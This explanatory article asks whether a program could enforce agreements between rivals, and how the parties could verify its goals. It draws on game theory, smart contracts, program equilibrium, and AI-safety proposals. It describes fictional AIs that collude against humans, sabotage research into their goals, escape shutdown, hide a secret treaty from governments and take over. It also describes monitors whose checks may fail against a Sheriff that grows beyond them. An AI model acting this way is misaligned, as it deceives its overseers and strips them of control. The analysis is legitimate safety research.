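# Single-purpose enforcement agents: can a program be limited to enforcing agreements, and how could the parties check that it is?

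## What is a single-purpose enforcer, and what problem would it solve?

A single-purpose enforcer is a computer program whose only goal is that the parties to a particular agreement keep it. The parties might be states, firms, people or AI systems. They would have a reason to build one when a deal would benefit all of them, none of them trusts the others to honour it, and no court or ally can hold them to it. The idea draws on political science research on why rivals fight when both would prefer a settlement, and on AI safety research on what goals a program ends up with and whether anyone can tell what they are.

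### The commitment problem

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to have no more than a hundred missiles each. If both keep the deal, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one side breaks it, that side gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A breaks the deal | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

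If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the deal, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the deal whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both break it and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest case of a commitment problem, in which both parties would gain from a deal but neither relies on it because each would also gain by breaking it.

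This can happen even when neither side is malicious or badly informed about the other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, even though each understands the other's motives perfectly.

The usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is repetition. If A and B expect to deal with each other for decades, each can threaten to stop cooperating after a breach. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), *Part I*, gave a related answer to an imagined "Foole" who breaks his covenants whenever it pays. He argued that such a man can find allies only through their mistakes, which he can't sensibly count on. But the threat to stop cooperating fails if the breach kills the victim, as when one gunslinger shoots another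 in the back. Fearon points out that in such cases no amount of future dealing makes cooperation possible.

He also worked out when the advantage of striking first is too large for any bargain to last. Let A and B divide something worth 1, with a share x for A. Let f be A's chance of winning a war that A starts, s be A's chance of winning a war that B starts, and c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. A prefers peace if x is at least f − c_A, and B prefers peace if x is at most s + c_B. Some x satisfies both only if f − s ≤ c_A + c_B, meaning that the advantage of striking first is no larger than the combined cost of war. With f = 0.7, s = 0.3 and costs of 0.15 each, the advantage is 0.4 and the costs add up to 0.3, so every division leaves at least one side with a reason to attack. An even split would still be better for both than a war in which neither strikes first, but it can't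 last without someone to enforce it.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many real wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who held extreme views about the value of striking first, did not reason this way. He gives more weight to shifts in power. A rising state cannot commit itself to not using its future strength, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. A guarantor of agreements would solve this problem too.

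### What an enforcer changes

If the parties add an enforcer that detects a breach with probability p and imposes a penalty F when it does, a party that breaks the deal faces an expected penalty of pF.

- If B keeps the deal, A expects 5 − pF from breaking it and 3 from keeping it. Keeping is at least as good when pF ≥ 2.
- If B breaks the deal, A expects 1 − pF from breaking it and 0 from keeping it. Keeping is at least as good when pF ≥ 1.

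An expected penalty of 2 satisfies both, so once pF is at least 2, keeping the deal is best for A whatever B does, and likewise for B. Hobbes stated the same rule without the probability when he wrote that the common power must threaten "some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". The penalty has to be larger when detection is uncertain, so at p = 0.1, F would have to be at least 20.

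If p = 0.8 and F = 2.5, then pF is 2, exactly at the threshold, and a lone breaker expects 5 − 2 = 3, the same as from keeping the deal. If A believes the detection rate is only 0.75, the expected penalty falls to 1.875 and A expects to do better by breaking the deal. Sensible parties would want some margin, such as F = 3, which raises pF to 2.4 when p = 0.8.

An enforcer that falls short of the threshold can also leave each side wanting to be the only one that cheats. At pF = 1.5, A prefers to break the deal if B keeps it (a payoff of 3.5 rather than 3) but to keep it if B breaks it (0 rather than −0.5). Whichever side breaks the deal first may then win.

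The condition also assumes that the enforcer never penalises a party that kept the deal. If it does so with probability q, keeping the deal is worth 3 − qF and the requirement becomes (p − q)F ≥ 2. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the minimum F rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

### Observe, judge, punish, be believed

To get a high p, the enforcer has to observe what the parties do and judge whether it amounts to a breach. Hobbes called the first a question "Of Fact" and the second a question "Of Right". Suppose satellites show 104 missiles in A's territory, and A replies that four of them are training rounds without engines. The enforcer can observe the count, but it has to judge whether the agreement covers training rounds, and the text may not settle it. Baliga and Sjostrom, in a survey of the economics of war, describe peace agreements as incomplete contracts that are difficult to enforce. An incomplete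 contract does not specify what should happen in every case.

The enforcer must be able to impose the penalty F on a party that resists. A and B must also believe that it can, because they act on their own estimates of p and F. If the true pF is 4 but A estimates it at 1, the enforcer will not deter A.

Within a country, courts backed by police do all of this fairly well, because the state is stronger than almost anyone who appears in court. When the parties are stronger than any court, judges can still hear the evidence and rule, but F falls to whatever the loser will accept.

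An ally might supply the missing force. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examined 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Seventeen of them reached formal peace negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire, so the enemies could often agree on terms, but they lacked a way to survive the period after disarming. When an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, negotiations always succeeded, and otherwise they usually failed. The pattern rests on few cases, though, and outside powers may have offered guarantees mostly where peace was already likely.

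According to Walter, a credible guarantor needs an interest in upholding the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. Hardly any third state has enough force to guarantee a deal between two great powers. The interest condition is also a problem, because it can conflict with impartiality. Walter counts alliance loyalties and old colonial ties among the things that make a guarantor's promise believable, whereas Hobbes held that nobody should accept an arbitrator who stands to gain more from one side's victory than from the other's. The ideal guarantor would strongly want the deal to hold but have no stake in which side benefits.

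States and people seldom have enforcement as their only goal. A program might, if someone could give it that goal alone, and this seems to be the strongest reason for considering a program. The forum post *Freeing Thucydides*, which presents itself as speculative, argues that rival powers have never had a global institution they could trust with the force needed to bind them. It argues that an AI system in control of weapons could plausibly come with strong guarantees that it will follow a fixed set of rules.

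### Narrow goals and narrow behaviour

A system's goal is the outcome it chooses its actions to bring about and keeps pursuing when circumstances change. A *narrow goal* concerns only whether the parties keep one agreement. *Narrow behaviour* is action that stays within the means and scope the parties intended.

An enforcer with a narrow goal can still take sweeping action. For example, an enforcer whose whole goal is that neither A nor B ever has more than a hundred missiles could count missiles and fine the offender, as the parties intended. It could also pursue the same goal by seizing every factory capable of making a missile.

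Control of the factories would be an *instrumental goal* here, one that a system pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Money, computing power and the enforcer's own continued operation could also become instrumental goals. How far the enforcer would pursue them depends partly on its task. A *bounded task* has a fixed end, a budget or a standard of "good enough", such as inspecting twenty silos by Friday and reporting the count. Making sure that nobody ever breaches the agreement is open-ended, because one more precaution can nearly always make a breach slightly less likely.

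A *hidden goal* is one that a system has but does not show under ordinary testing, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* opens with a fictional example, set in March 2028, in which an AI model called CoCo-Q has the hidden goal of gaining power over the future. It knows that it is too weak to take power and that its developer is watching, so most of the time it does what people ask. In areas where its work is hard to evaluate, it protects its chance of gaining power by quietly sabotaging research that could reveal or change its goals.

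### What an enforcer is not

A mediator helps A and B find terms both can accept, and has no power over what they do afterwards. A monitor raises p but imposes no penalty. It tells B that A has cheated and leaves the response to B, which can be enough if B can still respond. Walter observes that states often accept the risk of a treaty because they keep their armies, so a state that is cheated is not necessarily worse off than before. Factions in a civil war have to disband theirs, and a report of cheating after that comes too late.

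Rivals could also jointly build a successor, an AI system that pursues a weighted blend of both parties' values. It would make decisions in place of A and B, and it would drop the missile limit if the limit turned out to serve those combined values poorly. An enforcer lets A and B keep their own goals and make their own choices on everything except missiles, and it holds them to the agreed limit even if the limit stops serving them well.

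An agent that works for one side but has legal limits is closer to an enforcer. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals (the people or bodies they act for) only within the bounds of the law. *Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to states, whose agents would refuse instructions that breach a chosen treaty. Such an agent still serves one side, whereas an enforcer serves neither and acts against a side that cheats, even by means that don't involve the enforcer.

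### Who the parties might be

States are the most obvious parties that might need such an enforcer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs and limiting dangerous research. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Two competing firms that agree on common safety measures would also be tempted to do less than they agreed.

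The parties could also be AI systems. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that even systems with broadly good aims could fall into competition and failed bargains. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments, for instance by deploying subagents that follow auditable instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists devices that enforce commitments between agents among the things such agents will need. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that the power to commit makes conflict worse if each side can lock in its demands before they have agreed on anything and the demands are incompatible. This warning applies to every kind of enforcer.

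Finally, people might make a deal with an AI system, for example to pay it for revealing that its goals differ from those its developer intended. Courts are strong enough to enforce such a deal, but they are of little direct use to the AI. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, notes that AI systems lack legal personhood, and so suggests that the developer sign contracts with named people instead. Mikhail Samin replied that the AI could hardly verify that the contract exists, since the developer might have faked everything the AI sees. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, doubted that an AI would expect fair treatment from courts that humans created for humans. In the payoff example, this means that even if the court has a large F and a decent p, the AI has no good reason to believe that it does.

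### Two separate questions

It is unclear whether anyone can make a program whose only goal is to enforce one agreement. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them line by line. Scher and colleagues point out that no one can manually adjust an AI's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to give it a particular goal.

A separate question is whether a party that did not make the program can know its goal. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how it will behave, and that someone could subtly sabotage a system that the rivals trained together. It replies that verification doesn't have to be perfect for the rivals to reach an agreement, only good enough.

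How confident a party must be in the enforcer before signing depends on how much it would lose if betrayed. Suppose A builds the enforcer and B thinks it is sound with probability r. If it is sound, both sides keep the deal and B gets 3. If A has secretly made it overlook A's own breaches, A cheats and B gets 0. Without a deal, B gets 1. B should therefore sign if 3r ≥ 1, which means r must be at least 1/3. But if betrayal means destruction and B's payoff is −100 instead of 0, B needs 3r − 100(1 − r) ≥ 1, so r must be at least about 0.98. Walter found the same reluctance in civil wars, where a disarmament plan that is 95 percent free of risk may look acceptable on paper but still be too dangerous for the group that has to disarm.

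So A could build exactly the enforcer it promised, and B might still refuse to sign because it cannot tell that enforcer from a rigged one. Or both sides could run every test they can think of, sign with confidence, and give control of their missiles to a program with a hidden goal.

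## What enforcers have been proposed?

Hardly anyone has worked out the design of an enforcer in detail. The idea is at least as old as the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), in which an alliance of planets has given robots irrevocable power to act against any aggressor. The more developed designs come from discussions among people interested in AI safety and from two works of fiction about the near future. Nobody has built any of them. They differ most in how much of A's and B's power the enforcer takes over.

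### Merging into one machine

Two AI systems that want to make a deal could show each other their source code, the instructions they run on, but either could show one program and run another. Tim Freeman suggested that one system build a new copy of itself from scratch while the other watches, then hand its resources to the copy and shut down. The other system would know what the copy runs because it watched the construction.

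Wei Dai, a computer engineer, pointed out that two systems could use the same procedure to merge:

1. A proposes a program, B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree on one.
2. They build a machine to run it, and each watches to make sure that the machine runs the agreed program.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the machine and shuts down.

Dai called the technique secure joint construction. He compared it to a court that enforces contracts, except that it doesn't require a trusted third party. It also doesn't require anyone strong enough to punish A and B, because they no longer exist after the third step and so can't break the deal.

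Dai described a simple game to show why neither side would gain by holding back at the third step. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then chooses whether to transfer its resources. If a player does, the machine makes all of that player's moves from then on. The agreed program cooperates if every player submitted it and transferred its resources, and otherwise it defects.

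With the payoffs from the missile example, this works out as follows:

- If both sides transfer, the machine keeps the deal for both of them and each gets 3.
- If B transfers and A holds back, the machine breaks the deal on B's behalf. A then gets 1 by breaking it too, or 0 by keeping it.
- If A transfers and B holds back and breaks the deal, the machine breaks it on A's behalf. A gets 1, the same as it would have got without transferring.

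So A loses nothing by transferring first. Dai suggested writing this into the program, so that if only A transfers, the machine does exactly what A would have done by itself.

The game assumes that the machine can verify whether both sides have handed over everything. In practice, A could transfer eighty missiles and hide twenty. The game also assumes that each side can watch the construction closely enough to catch any tampering, which is itself a large problem. Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the necessary technology would exist.

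The agreed program determines the machine's goal. Dai had in mind a program that would make all of the parties' later decisions, so his machine is closer to a joint successor than to an enforcer. He first proposed a version on the SL4 mailing list, where he posted between 2002 and 2008, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In that version, the machine would use Bayesian aggregation, which combines several parties' beliefs and preferences into one set.

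Dai later decided that this might not give everyone a reason to join. Suppose the machine weights A's payoff by 0.7 and B's by 0.3, then adds them. Keeping the deal scores 3. Letting A build missiles while B keeps to the limit scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, so the machine would choose that. B would get 0, although it could have had 1 by refusing to merge. Dai therefore turned to cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide the gains from an enforceable agreement so that every member is willing to take part.

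That rules out deals that leave someone worse off than with no deal, but many others remain. For example, the machine could draw lots, so that with probability 1/3 both sides keep to a hundred missiles and with probability 2/3 only B does. A's expected payoff is then about 4.33 and B's is 1, which is no more than B would get without a deal. The reverse lottery favours B just as heavily. The machine can enforce either lottery or anything in between, but the procedure gives A and B no way to choose among them.

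One critic told Dai that bargaining produces agreements, so a scheme that starts from an agreement assumes the bargaining problem is already solved. The critic added that the two systems might agree to a merger that turns out badly for one of them. Dai replied that he had deliberately left bargaining aside. He assumed the systems had some way to reach agreements and wanted to replace only the courts that would otherwise enforce them.

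This seems a reasonable way to divide the problem, because rivals can often agree on terms, as Walter found in civil wars. But a joint machine has to act in cases the parties never discussed. If A and B have not settled whether training rounds count as missiles, the program needs a rule for deciding, and they will have to bargain over that rule before construction starts.

States can't shut down and let a machine replace them, but they could jointly build a much narrower one that only counts missiles and penalises whichever side has too many. The states would keep their armies and factories, so the enforcer would again need enough force to punish one that resists. A full merger avoids this problem only because the parties give up everything they have.

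### Gateway, Watcher, Monitor and Sheriff

Douglas Reay's design keeps the parties running and splits enforcement among several programs. The parties here are a group of AI systems, perhaps twenty of roughly equal ability, that have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves. They need to hold each other to the limit and to deal with any outside AI that ignores it. Reay gives this work to four kinds of program:

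- **The Gateway** controls a network of computers. It grants programs time-limited access according to a formula that the members have agreed.
- **A Monitor** reads the inner workings of one member and checks whether that member is keeping the rules.
- **The Watcher** looks for signs of AI activity on computers outside the network.
- **A Sheriff** starts work when the Watcher or a Monitor raises the alarm. It investigates, proposes a response for the members to confirm, and then carries it out.

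A and B could divide the enforcement of a missile limit in a similar way. One program would check A's declared missiles, another would check B's, and a third would search for undeclared sites. The Gateway might control launch codes that all the missiles need. Only the Sheriff would need to be able to destroy a missile that its owner wanted to keep.

Reay describes how a new member would join:

1. The members set up a Monitor with a fixed budget of computing time, to be spent over a fixed number of days. Everyone can read its code, including the newcomer.
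2. When all of them are satisfied, each sends the Gateway a signed message approving the Monitor. The message includes a hash, a short string computed from the code, so that nobody can swap in a different program afterwards.
3. The Gateway launches the Monitor.
4. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that follows the group's rules, and gives the Monitor permission to read it.
5. If the Monitor finds that this version complies, the Gateway starts running it on the network.
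6. Just before the Monitor's time runs out, a more capable Monitor takes over from it.

Since there is never a gap between Monitors, the newcomer can show that it followed the rules when it joined and has not since changed itself in ways that its Monitor couldn't understand. The procedure covers only the copy on the network, so the Watcher has to find any old copy of the newcomer that keeps running elsewhere.

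In a simpler version, two AIs, Peter and Paul, use a monitor that could protect each side's secrets. Both read the monitor's source code, then give it live access to their own code and goals. The monitor publishes whether each AI is currently keeping the rules, but neither AI can see the rest of the monitor's working memory, so Peter can learn that Paul has passed without learning how Paul works. If the monitor lacks the computing power to understand Paul's latest code, it reports that instead. States would value this secrecy because one could learn that another has no more than a hundred missiles without learning where they are.

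The Gateway is the easiest of the four to trust because it follows mechanical rules and doesn't need much intelligence. A Monitor needs more because it has to understand a capable AI, but its task is limited to watching one member, with a fixed budget, until a set date.

The Watcher's task is open-ended, because a new AI could appear at any time. Reay treats it as a full AI and a member of the group, with a goal that the ordinary members can change, and he puts it under a Monitor of its own. The Watcher also has to keep up as other AIs improve. The members would donate out-of-date pieces of their own code and test the combination before using it, rather than let the Watcher improve itself. They could also run several Watchers made from different donations, which would make it harder for one member to blind them all.

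The Sheriff is the hardest part of the design. A rogue AI might discover how to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently. If twenty equal members each lend the Sheriff 90 percent of their computing power, the Sheriff has eighteen times one member's full share. A rogue that made this discovery with only one full share would still be more than fifty times as effective as the Sheriff. Reay accepts that the group could not rely on the Sheriff to win in such a case unless the Gateway controlled all of the rogue's computers, or at least some that the rogue couldn't do without.

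Against a less extreme rogue, the Sheriff could win by improving itself faster, since it starts with more computing power. But by the time it has overtaken the rogue, its code may be too complex for any member, or any Monitor the members could write in time, to check. Reay notes that a Sheriff this far ahead could quite plausibly persuade people to give it the whole network, then kill the other AIs along with the rogue. The members are supposed to confirm its plan first, but that offers little protection if they can't understand it.

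The members must then trust the Sheriff to shut itself down. Reay argues that a Sheriff is still easier to design safely than an AI that runs the world, mainly because its task is short. That may be a good reason to expect fewer mistakes in describing the task, but if someone does make one, the members cannot stop a program that has become more powerful than all of them.

### Consensus-1

In two fictional scenarios, the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, has imagined an enforcer that governs whole countries. The first scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a race between the United States and China to build AI systems far more capable than people. It has two endings and recommends neither. It compares guessing what such systems would do to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

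In the darker ending, the American system Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart both have goals their developers did not intend, and they have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and by 2029 both countries have enormous arsenals. After much debate, in which both governments rely on their AIs, the two countries agree to stop the buildup.

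The AIs propose the central term of the peace deal, which is that a single new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. They design it and its hardware together, and it is meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces all the chips that run Agent-5, and China goes through a similar procedure. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

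The deal holds in a sense, because the real parties were the two AIs rather than the two countries, and Consensus-1 keeps to their compromise. International monitors can confirm that the old chips are gone, but not what goals the new system has. The advertised goal of making two countries flourish is also far too broad for an enforcer, because it could justify almost any action. A limit of a hundred missiles per country would at least give the parties something definite to check.

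### Replacing both sides' systems in stages

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues mention a narrower alternative, a superintelligent system that always obeys the treaty the parties agreed to. They think building one is impossible today but will be easy once developers have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They reason that if a developer can make such a system follow a company's written specification, it can also make one follow a treaty.

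"Easy" may be too strong even then. A company can revise its specification when it discovers a gap, but A and B would have to agree on every revision, and by the time they discover a gap, each will know which reading favours it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues still expect the changeover to be tricky. Both countries would gradually replace their old AI systems with the treaty-bound one, each monitoring the other. If one side defected when the replacement was 30 percent complete, they write, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure already running the new system, as well as all of its adversary's.

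If each side starts with 100 units of computing power, and computing power is a rough measure of fighting strength, the balance at each stage looks like this:

| Share replaced on both sides | Defector's strength | Strength against it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 105 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 60% | 40 | 160 |

Defecting becomes steadily less attractive, but there is hardly any deterrent at first. The two sides also have to replace their systems at the same pace. Suppose A has replaced 30 percent of its systems and B has replaced none. If B defects, its 100 units face A's remaining 70 plus the 30 that run the new system, which is an even fight. If A defects, its 70 units face B's 100 plus those 30. Each side would therefore prefer the other to go first, a small commitment problem that very small alternating steps would reduce.

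Both sides could also hide data centres that still run their old systems. According to the appendix, once most of a country's infrastructure runs the new system, that system will find and expose the country's own hidden sites. A treaty-following agent would only refuse to help hide them.

All of this protects A and B from each other, as long as the new system follows the treaty. If it has a hidden goal, every stage gives it more power, and by the end no rival system is left to oppose it. In the story, Consensus-1 takes over this way.

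### A second, secret agreement

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario that is also fictional, reuses Consensus-1 in a different plot. It has three leading AIs. Elara-3 faithfully serves the United States. Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, secretly pursues its own goals. So does Agent-4, an American system that escaped when its developer was about to shut it down. Over a dozen governments have begun to use Agent-4.

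By the end of 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many weapons, but they estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. After a drone strike on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war, they secretly offer Elara-3 a settlement. They will leave Earth alone in exchange for 75 percent of the rest of the universe, with 50 percent going to Deep-2 and 25 percent to Agent-4. Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. The offer gives Agent-4 and Deep-2 more than their strength would justify, but Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything.

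The three AIs then design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms control treaty that restricts AI development and the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House about both agreements, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 mention only the treaty to the governments they advise.

To enforce the treaty, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs want new chips that can run nothing else, and manufacturing enough of them will take nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train new systems. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 percent of the total. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit has replaced the ban on AI progress. A program with that much control comes close to what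 the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Even the AIs that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely confident that they built the secret agreement into its goals, though they did. Consensus-1 acts as an impartial arbiter between them, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space. China's government, which Deep-2 had advised, later falls to a campaign that Elara-3 supports.

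The scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because they want protection from their neighbours. The AIs are right to trust it, since they designed it, but many world leaders trust it mistakenly. The leaders accept it because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, are far less intelligent than the AIs they are dealing with, and have few alternatives apart from war.

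This failure differs from the one in the 2025 story. Suppose A and B let AI advisers design their enforcer. The program might have no goal except to enforce agreements, and it might pass every test of whether it holds both sides to a hundred missiles, but it could still be enforcing another agreement that neither A nor B has ever seen. To rule this out, they would have to know everything the program enforces, which they could not learn by testing it on the missile limit.

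The two stories are weak evidence that rivals would build something like Consensus-1, because the second took the idea from the first. Its author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it enforced a treaty that protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both and isn't sure whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the 2025 scenario, found the route to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

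### How the designs compare

In these designs, an enforcer with a narrow goal does not reliably have limited power. The Sheriff has one opponent and one task, yet it may need to become more capable than anyone who could check it. The Gateway stays simple, but it works only against programs that need something it controls.

| Design | Breadth of goal | Power needed | How the parties would check it |
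|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | Whatever the parties agree, from one missile limit to all their decisions | Everything they own, in a full merger | Each watches the construction |
| Gateway | Applying fixed rules about access | Control of computers that members need | Members agree on mechanical rules in advance |
| Monitor | Checking one member for a fixed period | Enough computing power to understand that member | Everyone reads its code before launch |
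| Watcher | Open-ended search for outside AIs | About as much as an ordinary member | A Monitor watches it, and members test its code |
| Sheriff | Stopping one rogue | More than the rogue has | Members confirm its plan but may not understand its code |
| Treaty-bound system (2025 appendix) | Obeying one treaty | Most of both countries' AI infrastructure | Each side monitors the other's replacement |
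| Consensus-1 (2025 fiction) | Officially the flourishing of both countries; really the goals of two AIs | The chips that ran both countries' leading AIs | Monitors confirm the replacement of chips |
| Consensus-1 (2026 fiction) | One public treaty and one secret agreement | Most of the world's AI chips | Inspections and special chips; most governments don't know its full purpose |

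## Can a deal be enforced without an agent that wants to enforce it?

Reay's Gateway hardly needs a goal, because it only applies fixed rules about which programs may use a network of computers. If A and B could enforce their missile limit with similar machinery, they would not have to worry about what an enforcer might do to pursue its goal. They could put deposits under the control of fixed code, build the limits into hardware, or have each side's own AI agents refuse to take part in a breach.

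### Deposits and fixed code

In an escrow arrangement, A and B give something valuable to a third party until both have done what they promised. For the missile deal it might work like this:

1. A and B each hand over a deposit and agree in writing when they get it back.
2. On an agreed date, the escrow holder checks how many missiles each side has.
3. A side with no more than a hundred gets its deposit back, and a side with more loses it.

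The deposit is the penalty F, paid in advance. In the missile example, a deposit worth 3 is large enough if the chance of detection is 80 percent. The escrow holder never has to overpower A, because it already has the money. But a deposit deters A only if A would still care about losing it after a successful breach. If the breach would let A conquer B, A may not be able to afford a large enough deposit.

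A and B also have to decide what happens to a lost deposit. If it goes to B, B gains from a false accusation, so the escrow holder should probably destroy it.

The escrow holder might steal the money or favour one side. A smart contract replaces the holder with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain by running the same code and comparing results. A and B agree on the program, publish it on the blockchain and transfer their deposits to it. The program releases the money when its conditions are met, and neither party can change it unless they included a way to do so. This works well if everything the deal concerns is on that blockchain. For example, two strangers can exchange one digital currency for another because the program completes both transfers or neither.

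Missiles are not on the record, though, so someone has to report to the code how many A has. Programmers call this source an oracle. If there is only one, A and B must again trust a third party. If there are five and the majority decides, A has to corrupt three of them. An unpunished breach is worth 2 more to A than keeping the deal, so A could pay each of the three up to about 0.67 without ending up worse off. The oracles could put down deposits of their own and lose them for false reports, but then the code needs another source to establish which reports were false.

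Code can also go wrong when it has all the facts it needs. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into the DAO, a fund run by a smart contract. Members voted on which projects to support, and anyone who disagreed could split off with their share. When a member did so, the code made a payment before it set the member's balance to zero. That June, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting the same split again. The balance had not changed yet, so the code processed the request again. By repeating this, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund, into a new fund.

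The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so arguably the attacker had broken no rule. Most Ethereum users didn't accept that. The code locked the ether in the new fund for several weeks, and during that time most of the network switched to software that returned it to the investors. A minority refused to switch and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic.

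So the investors got their money back because people outside the contract decided what it should have done and controlled enough of the network to make that happen. A missile treaty between two great powers has no such group of outsiders. Only A and B could override the code, and they would be on opposite sides of the dispute.

### Programs that read each other

A and B could avoid deposits if each let a program make its decision and each program could read the other. Tennenholtz analysed such games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The simplest solution is for both players to submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

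In the missile example, if both sides submit this program, each program finds that the other is identical and keeps the deal, so each side gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program breaks the deal, and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, a situation game theorists call a program equilibrium. Cooperation is stable even though A and B play only once and neither program has the goal of enforcing anything.

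Tennenholtz proved a more general result for games with any number of players. Each player submits a program that contains an agreed plan and, for every other player, a punishment to use if that player submits a different program. This can sustain any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In the missile game that minimum is 1. Like Dai's joint machine, the method can therefore stabilise a very lopsided deal as easily as a fair one.

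The rule about identical programs is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to the code makes the other program defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast, that an extra space would have the same effect. So would writing the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponent's code. He thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

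*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed programs that reason about what their opponents will do. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem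 it can prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could have got more by defecting. They designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator. This seems to make it worse than FairBot for enforcing a treaty, because if B's program would keep to a hundred missiles whatever A did, A's PrudentBot would break the deal and get a payoff of 5.

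Proofs are also hard to find when the opponent is a large neural network. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that proving anything about the network's output may be impossible. Running the opponent to see what it does seems easier, but if each program runs the other, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent facing this same program and copies its move. If ε is 0.1, two such programs run nine nested simulations on average before one of them cooperates outright. The program simulating it copies that choice, and so on up to the two real programs, which both cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then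 copies the opponent's last move.

Oesterheld's program cooperates outright one time in ten, so a side that always breaks the deal can exploit it. That side's expected payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, which is more than the 1 it would get against the rule about identical programs but much less than the 3 it would get by keeping the deal.

A third party makes this harder. If each program simulates both of the others, then with ε at 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work. If A's program simulates B and finds B breaking the deal, B may only be punishing C, so A may punish the wrong party. Cooper and colleagues avoid both problems by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. Each program can also see everything the others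 did at earlier steps. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's general result.

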